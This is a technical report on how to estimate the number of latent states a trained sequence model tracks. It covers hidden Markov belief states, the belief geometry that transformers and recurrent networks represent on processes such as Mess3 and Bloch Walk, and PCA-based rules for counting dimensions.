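# Estimating how many latent states a trained sequence model tracks

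## Sequence models, hidden states and beliefs

A sequence model, such as a language model, is a program that takes in a sequence item by item and assigns probabilities to what comes next. It represents the past as vectors of numbers. Across many inputs, those vectors may vary in hundreds of directions while the model's predictions depend on only a few quantities. We therefore can't determine how many quantities the model tracks from the length of the vectors or the number of directions in which they vary.

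Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want this number because it would help them tell whether an account of a network's internal variables is complete. If a network carries ten independent quantities forward and an explanation covers four, six are missing. Nobody has such a count for a large model. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of attempts to list the features that networks represent, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown. One list they review, for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, ran to 33.5 million learned directions, and its makers still expected the full inventory to be orders of magnitude larger. A count of dimensions would give the number of independent quantities an account has to cover, but it would not supply the inventory, since a network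 can represent more features than it has dimensions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also defines a test of completeness that doesn't require a count. The test leaves the variables named in an explanation unchanged, replaces all the others with values drawn from a baseline distribution, and checks whether the behaviour persists. But an explanation with redundant variables also passes, and one without them may pass while omitting something that matters only on rare inputs.

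### Tokens, activations and rank

A sequence is made up of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, and in toy experiments it is often a single letter or digit. In next-token prediction, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This is the only training signal, and it includes no description of what produced the sequence.

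A recurrent network keeps one vector, its recurrent state, and recomputes it at each token from the old state and the new token: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into $h_t$. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no such bottleneck. It processes all positions in parallel, and its attention layers bring information from earlier positions to later ones. Each position has its own vector, the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector that a network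 computes at one position is called an activation.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special significance, so one has to count directions in the stream rather than active coordinates.

To build the activation matrix, one runs the model on many contexts (a context is the string of tokens so far), records the activation for each, and stacks the activations as rows. Each row corresponds to a context and each column to a coordinate of the activation. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of fixed vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every row. If every row is a multiple of the same vector, the rank is one, however large the matrix is.

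Rank is brittle, though: a trace of noise in every coordinate generally pushes it to its maximum. Singular values give a graded version. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each consisting of a direction in activation space, a pattern of weights over the contexts, and a size. The directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the patterns. The sizes, in descending order, are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. A matrix with singular values 50, 30, 0.1, 0.1 and so on down to the last coordinate has full rank, yet two directions describe it almost perfectly. (Principal component analysis applies this decomposition to activations after subtracting their average.)

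### A process with two hidden states

Nobody knows how many latent states a model trained on text should track. The right number is clearer when researchers define the process that generates the data. The standard choice is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which switches at random between finitely many unseen states and emits visible tokens.

A simple example is a process with two hidden states, A and B, that emits a 1 or a 0 at each step. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. After each token, the process switches to the other state with probability 0.2. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

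Suppose states A and B are equally likely and a 1 arrives. A had a 0.9 chance of producing it and B a 0.1 chance, so by Bayes' rule the belief in A rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The process may then switch states. Adding the chance that it was in A and stayed to the chance that it was in B and moved gives a new belief in A of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. After the same two steps, a second 1 would raise this belief to about 0.777, while a 0 would lower it to about 0.344.

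The same update has a compact general form. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the next belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$. In the example, $T^{(1)}$ has rows (0.72, 0.18) and (0.02, 0.08). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), as before. Generalized HMMs use the same formula but don't require the matrix entries to be probabilities.

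This process has two states, but an observer needs to track only one number, the belief in A, because the beliefs in A and B sum to 1. That number can take infinitely many values, because each history of tokens leads to a different belief. After a 1, the belief in A is always between 0.629 and 0.782, and after a 0, it is always between 0.218 and 0.371. These ranges do not overlap, so one could identify the last token from the belief, undo the update, identify the token before it, and continue back to the start.

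*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) credits David Blackwell with discovering, in the 1950s, that even a simple HMM can require an observer to track infinitely many beliefs, and describes this as the generic case. In the paper's two-state example, the beliefs form a Cantor set, the set of points left after repeatedly removing the middle of every remaining piece of a line segment. A method that counts distinct beliefs would therefore return infinity for this process, while a method that counts the numbers needed to describe a belief would return one.

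Suppose a network models the two-state process and stores the belief $b$ in a 64-dimensional activation as $c + b\,v$, where $c$ and $v$ are fixed vectors. With the average subtracted, the activation matrix has rank one. If the network also writes the position in the sequence along a second direction, $w$, which no later computation reads, the rank rises to two but the predictions do not change. The latent state, which is the information about the past that the network carries forward and that affects the future, still has one dimension.

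### Mess3 and the fractal in the residual stream

Much of the experimental work on beliefs inside networks uses a three-state process called Mess3, which Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) used as an example in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*. Each hidden state has its own letter, A, B or C. In the version relevant here, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05. The state it lands in then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

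A belief about Mess3 consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so two numbers determine it and it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. From the centre, observing a single A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), close to A's corner. Each letter's update squeezes the whole triangle into a part of itself. Repeating these updates in every possible order produces copies of the picture inside other copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. For a noisier setting of the process, Marzen and Crutchfield plotted 21,523,360 beliefs, the number of possible histories of up to fifteen letters.

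Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer trained on nothing but the letters would come to hold these beliefs. Their network had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten letters. After training it on freshly generated sequences, they ran it on every possible input and recorded the activations at every position. Since they had the transition matrices, they could also compute, for each input, the belief $b_i$ that an ideal observer would hold after the same letters. They then looked for a matrix $W$ and an offset $c$ that minimise

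$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for input $i$. This is ordinary linear regression. A map of this kind can shift, stretch, rotate and flatten a cloud of points, but it cannot bend one. There are 59,049 ten-letter sequences, and the map has 65 adjustable numbers for each of its three outputs, so it has little freedom to draw an intricate figure that is not already in the activations.

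In the final layer, a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the error fell along with the network's prediction loss. When Shai and colleagues fitted the projection on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest, the error stayed similar. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

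A good linear fit alone is weaker evidence than it looks. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports regressions on transformers trained on data from interacting processes, one of them Mess3. The fit had an R² (the share of variance in the beliefs that it accounts for) of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Presumably an untrained network already spreads information about recent tokens across its activations, and a linear map can assemble a rough belief from it. Training adds the remaining accuracy, which is needed to recover the fine detail when the beliefs form a fractal.

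Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that the beliefs are a linear function of the next-letter probabilities. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.11375 + 0.65875 times the belief in A's state, and likewise for B and C. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can distinguish which of the two a network represents on Mess3.

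The 2024 experiment addressed that with a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match). This process has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next token. The trained network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched the distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. Two beliefs that imply the same probabilities for the next token can imply different ones for a later token, so a network that merged them would predict the later token less well. It has been proved that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its state contains everything in the past that bears on the whole future. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the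 same is true of a transformer's residual stream when all layers are taken together. The exclusive-or network fits this hypothesis, since no single layer contained the full set of beliefs but the concatenated layers did. Counting dimensions at only one layer of that network could therefore have missed part of its state.

The 2024 paper makes two qualifications. Its experiments showed that the beliefs are present in the activations, but did not test whether the network computes them by anything like Bayesian updating. A transformer also does not need to lay the beliefs out linearly, since one built by hand solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without doing so. Methods that count linear directions rely on the empirical finding that training produces a linear layout.

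The finding extends beyond toy networks. Balcells and colleagues prompted six open language models, without further training, with long sequences from 40 different HMMs, most of them designed for the study. Linear maps recovered the beliefs from the residual stream with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, while the beliefs for processes such as Mess3 vary in two.

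In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer beforehand and used it in their analysis. The regression for Mess3 had three outputs that sum to one, so its output could span at most two dimensions, whatever the other 62 directions of the activation space contained. It confirmed that the activations contained a state of the expected size but could not have discovered that size. Natural language has no transition matrices from which to compute beliefs, and Shai and colleagues expect the full set of beliefs to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, which would leave a transformer with a compressed version at best. The number of latent states then has to be estimated from the model's activations and outputs.

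## What the dimension of a latent state can mean

The two-state process has two hidden states, but its observer has to track only one number, which can take infinitely many values. The size of the state could therefore reasonably be given as two, one or infinity. At least six measures of size are in use, and they can differ even for simple processes, so an estimate means little unless the reader knows which measure the method targets.

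### Six quantities

Only the span is by definition a property of the network. It is the set of directions in which activations vary, and its dimension is the rank of the activation matrix after subtracting the average activation. The span depends on which contexts the network is run on, and it includes directions that later computations don't use.

The other quantities are defined from the probabilities of sequences. Two pasts belong to the same class if every possible future has the same probability after either one. An observer who remembers only the class predicts as well as one who remembers the whole past. Jurgens and Crutchfield call these classes causal states. The current class and the next token determine the next class, so the classes form an HMM, possibly with infinitely many states.

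The smallest HMM of a process has the fewest hidden states of any HMM that gives every sequence its correct probability. It can have far fewer states than there are classes, as in the two-state process, because an observer does not have to know which hidden state the process is in.

The linear dimension is the size of the smallest generalized HMM. A generalized HMM of size $m$ consists of a starting row vector $\eta_0$ with $m$ entries, an $m \times m$ matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token, and a column vector $\mathbf{1}$ that the sum of the matrices leaves unchanged, scaled so that $\eta_0 \mathbf{1} = 1$. The probability of a sequence is

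$$\Pr(x_1 \dots x_\ell) = \eta_0\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\, \mathbf{1}.$$

The matrix entries may be negative, as long as no sequence gets a negative probability. The state is updated after each token by the same formula as a belief. Its entries need not be probabilities, but together they determine the probability of every possible continuation. This report also calls such a vector a "belief", which is a loose but common usage.

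*Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes* (Monràs and Winter, 2014) points out that once entries no longer have to be probabilities, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of matrices yields only non-negative probabilities. However, ordinary linear algebra can find the smallest generalized HMM from the probabilities of sequences, while nobody has a general solution for finding the smallest HMM. *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) adds that any two smallest generalized HMMs of a process differ only by a change of coordinates. The linear dimension equals the rank of the process's Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each past and a column for each future.

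Some processes consist of several parts that run at once. If the parts have linear dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, the factored dimension is $\sum_{k=1}^{N} (d_k - 1)$, the total number of coordinates needed to describe each part's state separately.

The intrinsic dimension describes the set of beliefs that can occur. A curve has intrinsic dimension one and a surface two, no matter how many directions they bend in, and a fractal can fall in between. Jurgens and Crutchfield use a version called the information dimension. If we divide the space of beliefs into cells of width $\varepsilon$, and $H(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of the cell that contains the current belief, then the information dimension is the limit of $H(\varepsilon)/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as the cells shrink. This is the number of extra bits needed to locate a belief each time the cell width halves. For one setting of their two-state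 example, the beliefs form the Cantor set made by repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece. This set consists of two copies of itself, each a third of the size, so its dimension is $\log 2 / \log 3$, about 0.63, or less if some parts of the set are more likely than others.

### How the quantities bound one another

A state vector of size $d$ varies in only $d - 1$ directions. Every state satisfies $\eta \mathbf{1} = 1$, because the probabilities of all futures of a given length sum to one. Any two states therefore satisfy $(\eta - \eta')\mathbf{1} = 0$, so their difference is perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$. The states of a smallest generalized HMM still span all $d$ dimensions, because they lie on a flat surface that does not pass through the origin. A matrix of these states has rank $d$, but principal component analysis gives $d - 1$ because it subtracts the average first. This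 explains many cases where estimates appear to disagree by one.

With $d$ for the linear dimension, the quantities that depend only on the process as a whole fall into an order:

$$\text{intrinsic dimension} \;\le\; d - 1 \;<\; d \;\le\; \text{size of smallest HMM} \;\le\; \text{number of classes}.$$

The beliefs lie in a flat space of $d - 1$ dimensions, so the set of beliefs has dimension at most $d - 1$. Every HMM is also a generalized HMM, so the smallest generalized HMM cannot be larger than the smallest HMM. Because the classes of pasts form an HMM, the smallest HMM cannot have more states than there are classes.

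The number of hidden states an HMM needs to generate a process can exceed the process's linear dimension by any amount. The FRDN process, named after the initials of the statisticians who studied it, has two tokens, a linear dimension of four, and an angle as its parameter. Fanizza and colleagues report that if the angle is $s/t$ times $\pi$, with $s/t$ in lowest terms, the number of hidden states an HMM needs grows in proportion to $t$. If the angle is not a rational multiple of $\pi$, no finite HMM generates the process.

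Physicists count dimensions in yet another way, in which a qubit, the smallest quantum memory, has dimension two. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, prove that a process with a quantum model of dimension $q$ has a linear dimension of at most $q^2$. They also construct a process that reaches this limit, with a linear dimension of four and a quantum model that uses a single qubit.

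The dimension of the span has no fixed place in the order. If a linear map recovers the state of the smallest generalized HMM from the activations, the span has at least $d - 1$ dimensions, because a linear map cannot increase the dimension. A network that encodes the state nonlinearly can use fewer dimensions.

### Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon

| Process | Tokens | Classes of pasts | Smallest HMM | Linear dimension | Directions in which beliefs vary |
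|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state process | 2 | infinite | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mess3 | 3 | infinite | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | infinite | none finite | 3 | 2 |
| Moon | 3 | infinite | none finite | 3 | 2 |
| FRDN, irrational angle | 2 | infinite | none finite | 4 | 3 |

On Mess3 only the number of classes is infinite, while the smallest HMM and the linear dimension agree on three.

Bloch Walk separates those two. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, built it from repeated measurements of one qubit, but one can describe it without quantum mechanics. The state is a point in a disc, with a horizontal coordinate $x$ and a vertical coordinate $z$, written as the vector $(1, x, z)$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ picks out the first entry. With the paper's settings, the matrix for token 0 is

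$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 & 0.0687 \\ 0 & -0.2404 & 0 \\ 0.0687 & 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

so token 0 has probability $0.25 + 0.0687z$. Starting from the centre, a 0 moves the point up to $z = 0.275$, and another 0 moves it to $z = 0.511$. Token 1 pushes the point down in the same way, and tokens 2 and 3 push it right and left. The negative entry flips the other coordinate: if a 2 follows the first 0, the point lands at $x = 0.275$, $z = -0.264$.

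No finite HMM can reproduce these probabilities. Beliefs over finitely many hidden states fill a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each token's update takes that region into itself. The region keeps these properties in the coordinates of the smallest generalized HMM. Monràs and Winter restate a 1963 theorem that a finite HMM exists if and only if there is such a region.

Bloch Walk fails the test because one of its rotations cannot take any polygon into itself. In suitable coordinates, a 0 followed by a 2 rotates the disc by about 177.7 degrees, which is not a rational fraction of a full turn. If this rotation took a polygon into itself, the polygon would have to land exactly on itself, because rotations preserve area. Each corner would then land on a corner, and repeating the rotation enough times would return every corner to its starting point. This is impossible when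 the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Monràs and Winter use a similar argument for another qubit process, in which tokens rotate the state about three axes.

Three-by-three matrices generate the Moon process of Fanizza and colleagues exactly, but it has no finite quantum model either. Token a resets the state, and the effect of any string of b's and c's after that depends on one number, $t$. In the version that Riechers and colleagues used, $t$ goes up by 1 with each b and down by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ with each c. Up to scaling, the state is $(e^t, -1-t, -1)$. Because $\ln 2$ is irrational, the values of $t$ come arbitrarily close to every real number, and the states trace out an exponential curve. Fanizza and colleagues prove that only one closed region can hold the states of this process and that an exponential curve forms part of its boundary. Any region that a finite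 quantum system can provide is defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities, which cannot produce that curve.

The beliefs after a reset therefore have an intrinsic dimension of at most one, but they vary in two directions because the curve bends. A method that measures local dimension and a method that counts directions could give different results for Moon, and both results could be correct.

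### When dimensions add and when they multiply

The linear dimension grows quickly when a process has parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks into one stream. At each step the five parts emit one sub-token each, and a single token out of $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ stands for the combination. Nothing in the data marks which tokens share a sub-token. Each part has linear dimension three, and a state for the whole needs a coordinate for every combination of the parts' coordinates. The two ways of storing the state vary in

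$$\prod_k d_k - 1 = 3^5 - 1 = 242 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k (d_k - 1) = 5 \times 2 = 10$$

directions respectively. For two parts the joint number equals $(d_1 - 1) + (d_2 - 1) + (d_1 - 1)(d_2 - 1)$. The last term counts the coordinates that record correlations between the parts, and a factored representation omits them.

Two copies of the two-state process show when that is safe. Suppose that all four combinations of hidden states are equally likely and that the next token stands for a 1 from one copy and a 0 from the other. Taken alone, the copy that emitted the 1 now has a belief in A of 0.74, and the other has 0.26. The joint update gives the same answer. Since the copies run independently, the probability of a joint transition is the product of two separate ones. The sum over joint starting states splits into a product of two sums, and so does the normalising denominator. The belief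 that both copies are in A is $0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.1924$, and the other three combinations are products as well. The next update starts from a product and yields another product, so the beliefs never leave this form. In matrix notation, with $\otimes$ for the table of all products of entries,

$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\,(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}) = \eta_1 T_1^{(x)} \otimes \eta_2 T_2^{(x)}.$$

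The joint beliefs depend on only two numbers, $b$ and $b'$, but they form a curved surface in three dimensions because the product $bb'$ is not a linear function of $b$ and $b'$. Projecting this surface linearly onto $b$ and $b'$ merges no points, so the factored representation loses no information. The linear dimension of the process is still four, and that of the five-part process is still 243, even if a network stores ten numbers. A linear probe for the full joint state could therefore fail on a network that has all the information it needs.

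The argument requires each token's matrix to be a product of one matrix per part. Shai and colleagues call this conditional independence, and it is weaker than full independence. One part may still influence another through its sub-token, because the observed token reveals that sub-token and the observer can choose the right matrix for the influenced part. The starting belief must also be a product. This isn't automatic, because when one part drives another, the long-run distribution over their hidden states can contain correlations. Shai and colleagues note that repeated updates generally shrink such correlations.

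Noise that affects the whole token breaks the condition. Take the two copies again, and suppose that half the time a random combination replaces the true one. The observer sees a 1 from each copy. If the token is genuine, the observer's belief that each copy is in A is 0.74. If it is noise, that belief stays at 0.5. Both explanations are equally likely here, so the probability that both copies are in A is the average of $0.74^2$ and $0.5^2$, or 0.3988. Each copy alone is in A with probability 0.62, so if the copies were independent, the probability would be only $0.62^2$, or 0.3844. An average of products is generally not a product, and here the copies have become correlated, since learning that one is in A makes it more likely that the token was genuine and hence that the other is in A too.

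With noise of this kind, the factored dimension describes an approximation. The product of the separate beliefs is the closest product to the true joint belief in relative entropy, but it discards the correlation. A network must trade accuracy against the number of directions it uses. Shai and colleagues found that transformers start close to the factored dimension even when this makes them less accurate.

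### Bloch Walk and Moon inside trained networks

Even if a process has a small linear dimension, a network trained on it may not find that dimension. It might approximate Bloch Walk by memorising short strings of tokens, for example. Riechers and colleagues trained four kinds of network on each of four processes, Mess3, FRDN, Bloch Walk and Moon. One kind was a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 64. The others were a plain recurrent network and two gated ones, an LSTM and a GRU, each with four layers of 64 units. All learned to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens.

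For every possible context, the researchers joined the activations of all four layers at the last position into one vector. They then fitted a linear map with an offset from these vectors to the state of the smallest generalized HMM, weighting each context by its probability. To keep the fit from relying on tiny variations, they ignored directions whose singular values fell below a cutoff chosen by ten-fold cross-validation.

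They fitted the same kind of map in two controls. One used the networks before training, and the other replaced the target with beliefs from a finite approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk this approximation has $4^3 = 64$ states and each layer has 64 units, so a layer is large enough to represent it.

Trained networks of all four kinds fitted the small generalized HMMs closely, while untrained ones fitted them poorly. On Bloch Walk, the errors of the transformer and the LSTM fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to the 64-state approximation stayed poor throughout. The researchers also compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between their reconstructions from the activations. R² was 0.99 to 1.00 for the smallest generalized HMMs, but for the three-token approximations it was between 0.42 and 0.56 on Bloch Walk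 and 0.36 on Moon.

This is good evidence that the networks hold the low-dimensional state in linear form. Bloch Walk has 87,380 contexts of up to eight tokens, and the map has only 257 adjustable numbers for each output, so overfitting could hardly have produced the match. The comparison with finite HMMs is weaker evidence. After three tokens, the three-token approximation assigns all probability to a single state, so any two of its belief vectors are either identical or perpendicular. A larger HMM with graded beliefs might have fitted much better. The impossibility result also applies to sequences of unlimited length. A very large HMM can reproduce any process exactly for eight tokens, so finite hidden states could have solved the task the networks faced.

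Balcells and colleagues noted an ambiguity between beliefs and next-token probabilities on Mess3. It arises wherever the beliefs can be recovered from the probabilities. On Bloch Walk, the difference between the probabilities of tokens 0 and 1 gives $z$, and the difference between those of tokens 2 and 3 gives $x$. The beliefs can be recovered on Moon as well. FRDN is the exception, because its beliefs vary in three directions but its two tokens supply only one free probability. The transformer's activations fitted FRDN's beliefs too, but a good fit is much easier to get there. FRDN has only 510 contexts, and they lead to at most 16 distinct beliefs because one of its tokens resets the state.

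The word "quantum" in the paper's title refers to the smallest known description of the data. The networks are ordinary programs that store real numbers, and a disc is no harder for them to represent than a triangle.

### The process, the model and its activations

The networks in these experiments predicted well, so it made little difference whether a dimension belonged to the data or to the network. In general, though, the process that generated the data, the network's function from contexts to probabilities, and the network's activations are distinct. Multiplying a network's successive next-token probabilities gives a probability for every sequence, so the network defines its own process, with its own classes, smallest HMM and linear dimension. These match the data's only if the network predicts perfectly.

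An imperfect network can track less than the data requires. Suppose a network has learned four of the five parts above and predicts the fifth from its average frequencies alone. The process defined by its predictions has a linear dimension of $3^4 = 81$ instead of 243, and a factored representation of it varies in eight directions instead of ten. An accurate estimate for this network would be too low for the data. A crude model can also be larger than the process it imitates. The three-token approximation to Bloch Walk uses 64 states and still predicts poorly, although three dimensions are enough to predict the process exactly.

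Activations can hold more information than the network's own predictions need. Riechers and Elliott make this precise for any generalized HMM. They find the directions in the span of the reachable states that don't affect the probability of any future, and call these the inert history. The linear dimension is the dimension of this span minus that of the inert part. Suppose the hidden state of the two-state process also recorded whether the step number was odd or even. The model would have four states, and its beliefs would span four dimensions. Two of these would be inert because whether a step is odd or even doesn't affect the probability of any future, so the linear dimension would still be two.

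The dimension of a latent state also differs from the number of distinct activations. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) defines a network's state complexity as the number of values its hidden state can reach after $n$ tokens, in the limit where the weights grow so large that every unit saturates. A simple recurrent network with $k$ units can reach at most $2^k$ values at any length. For an LSTM the number can grow like $n^k$, and for a transformer it can grow exponentially, because a transformer keeps a vector for every position. Merrill's count describes an idealised network more than a trained one, because saturation rules out fractal codes, and the recurrent networks that Riechers and colleagues trained on Mess3 did represent its fractal.

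A transformer without saturation almost never maps two different contexts to the same point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under standard initialisation and training, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position, and it gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities. In the Moon process, everything before the latest a is irrelevant, but a trained transformer would still give slightly different predictions after two contexts that both end in a. If we group pasts only when such a model treats them identically, we just count prompts, so a useful count needs a tolerance for small differences.

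These proofs set no lower limit on the number of directions. In the two-state process, one exact number distinguishes every history, so a network could give each prompt its own activation even if all the activations lay on a single line.

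## Counting the directions that activations span

The number of directions in which activations vary is a more useful guide to the latent state than the number of distinct activations. The standard tool for counting these directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't require knowing what process generated the data.

PCA subtracts the average activation, then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Listed in descending order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$, they are called the spectrum, where $D$ is the number of entries in an activation vector. Each eigenvalue equals a squared singular value of the centred matrix divided by the number of contexts.

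Since noise leaves hardly any eigenvalue at exactly zero, researchers need a rule that turns the spectrum into a number smaller than the rank.

### Four rules applied to one spectrum

A variance threshold keeps the fewest directions that together account for a fraction $p$ of the variance:

$$k_p = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D} \ge p\Big\}.$$

The usual choice for $p$ is 0.95. For the elbow rule, one plots the eigenvalues, judges by eye where the curve bends from steep to flat, and stops counting there.

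The participation ratio avoids a cutoff:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $k$. It never exceeds the rank. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer count than the rank, and adds that this many of the largest eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

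The effective rank uses entropy instead. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ for the share of variance along direction $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

It also runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to $D$, when every direction has the same variance.

Suppose a spectrum has eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, and ninety-six eigenvalues of 0.05, for a total of 14.8. The first three sum to 9, or 60.8% of the total, so a 60% threshold gives a count of 3. A 95% threshold requires a sum of 14.06. The four large eigenvalues supply 10, and the remaining 4.06 requires 82 of the small ones, so the count is 86. The participation ratio is $14.8^2 / 30.24$, or about 7.2.

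| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| 60% of the variance | 3 |
| Elbow | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 7.2 |
| Effective rank, from the eigenvalues | 19.6 |
| 80% of the variance | 41 |
| Effective rank, from the singular values | 79.9 |
| 95% of the variance | 86 |
| Rank | 100 |

The rules differ mainly in how they treat the ninety-six small eigenvalues, which make up a third of the variance but less than 1% of the sum of squares. Without them, the participation ratio would be 3.3 and the effective rank 3.6, both below four because the four large eigenvalues are unequal. Including them roughly doubles the participation ratio and increases the effective rank more than fivefold. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of the variety in language models' answers, notes that the entropy is more sensitive to a heavy tail than the participation ratio is.

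Effective rank appears twice in the table because the term has more than one meaning. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines it for the singular values of any matrix. This definition gives the formula above when applied to the covariance matrix, and *NeuroLens* (2026) uses that formula for recordings of brain activity. The definition uses the square roots of the eigenvalues when it is applied to the centred activation matrix instead. These are much closer to one another, so the result quadruples. *Beliefs in feedback* uses the same term for a threshold count.

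The right count is four if the ninety-six small directions are noise, and a hundred if the model uses all of them. Only a threshold between about 61% and 67.5% gives four. The spectrum alone is not enough to tell which count is right, and noise and small samples also distort its tail.

Every count in the table except the rank also depends on the scale of the activations along each direction. If a network doubled its activations along one direction, the eigenvalue for that direction would quadruple, but a later layer could halve the corresponding weights and leave the predictions unchanged. The linear dimension of a process stays the same under any such change of coordinates.

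### Five parts hidden in 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues could calculate in advance what PCA should find in their 2026 experiment with three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. The vocabulary had 433 tokens, 432 for the combinations of sub-tokens and one to mark the start of a sequence. At the 95% threshold, the exact factored beliefs needed all 10 of their directions, but the exact joint beliefs needed only 135 of their 242, because most joint coordinates are products of small deviations in several parts and so vary little.

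One experiment used a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 120 numbers, trained on sequences of eight tokens. Before training, it took about 100 directions to account for 95% of the variance in the residual stream after the last layer. The count dropped below ten early in training and then settled at 11. In a second experiment, where each part's behaviour depended on the sub-tokens of the parts before it, the count was 10.

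A stream of 120 numbers can span at most 120 directions, so this network could not have reached the joint prediction of 135. The researchers therefore also trained networks with a stream of 480 numbers, more than enough to represent the joint beliefs, and the count was still near the factored prediction. Lengthening the sequences to 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

The choice of layer complicates the interpretation. The output of a transformer's last layer feeds only the prediction at its own position, and no later position can read it. When the five parts are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of five terms:

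$$\log \Pr(z_1, \dots, z_5) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \log \Pr(z_n).$$

A part with three sub-tokens can add at most two directions of variation to these log-probabilities, and a part with four can add at most three. All 432 log-probabilities therefore vary in at most $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$ directions. A perfect predictor needs at most 12 directions at its last layer, however it tracks the beliefs in earlier layers. The count of 11 is still evidence about those earlier layers, because the residual stream accumulates their outputs and a joint representation would probably still be partly present in it, but this evidence is weaker than it appears from the gap between 11 and 135.

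The embedding matrix, which supplies each token's initial vector at the input end of the network, supports the same conclusion. After training, it had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, and successive pairs of directions sorted the tokens by their sub-tokens. The network must have inferred the sub-tokens from how likely each token is to follow another.

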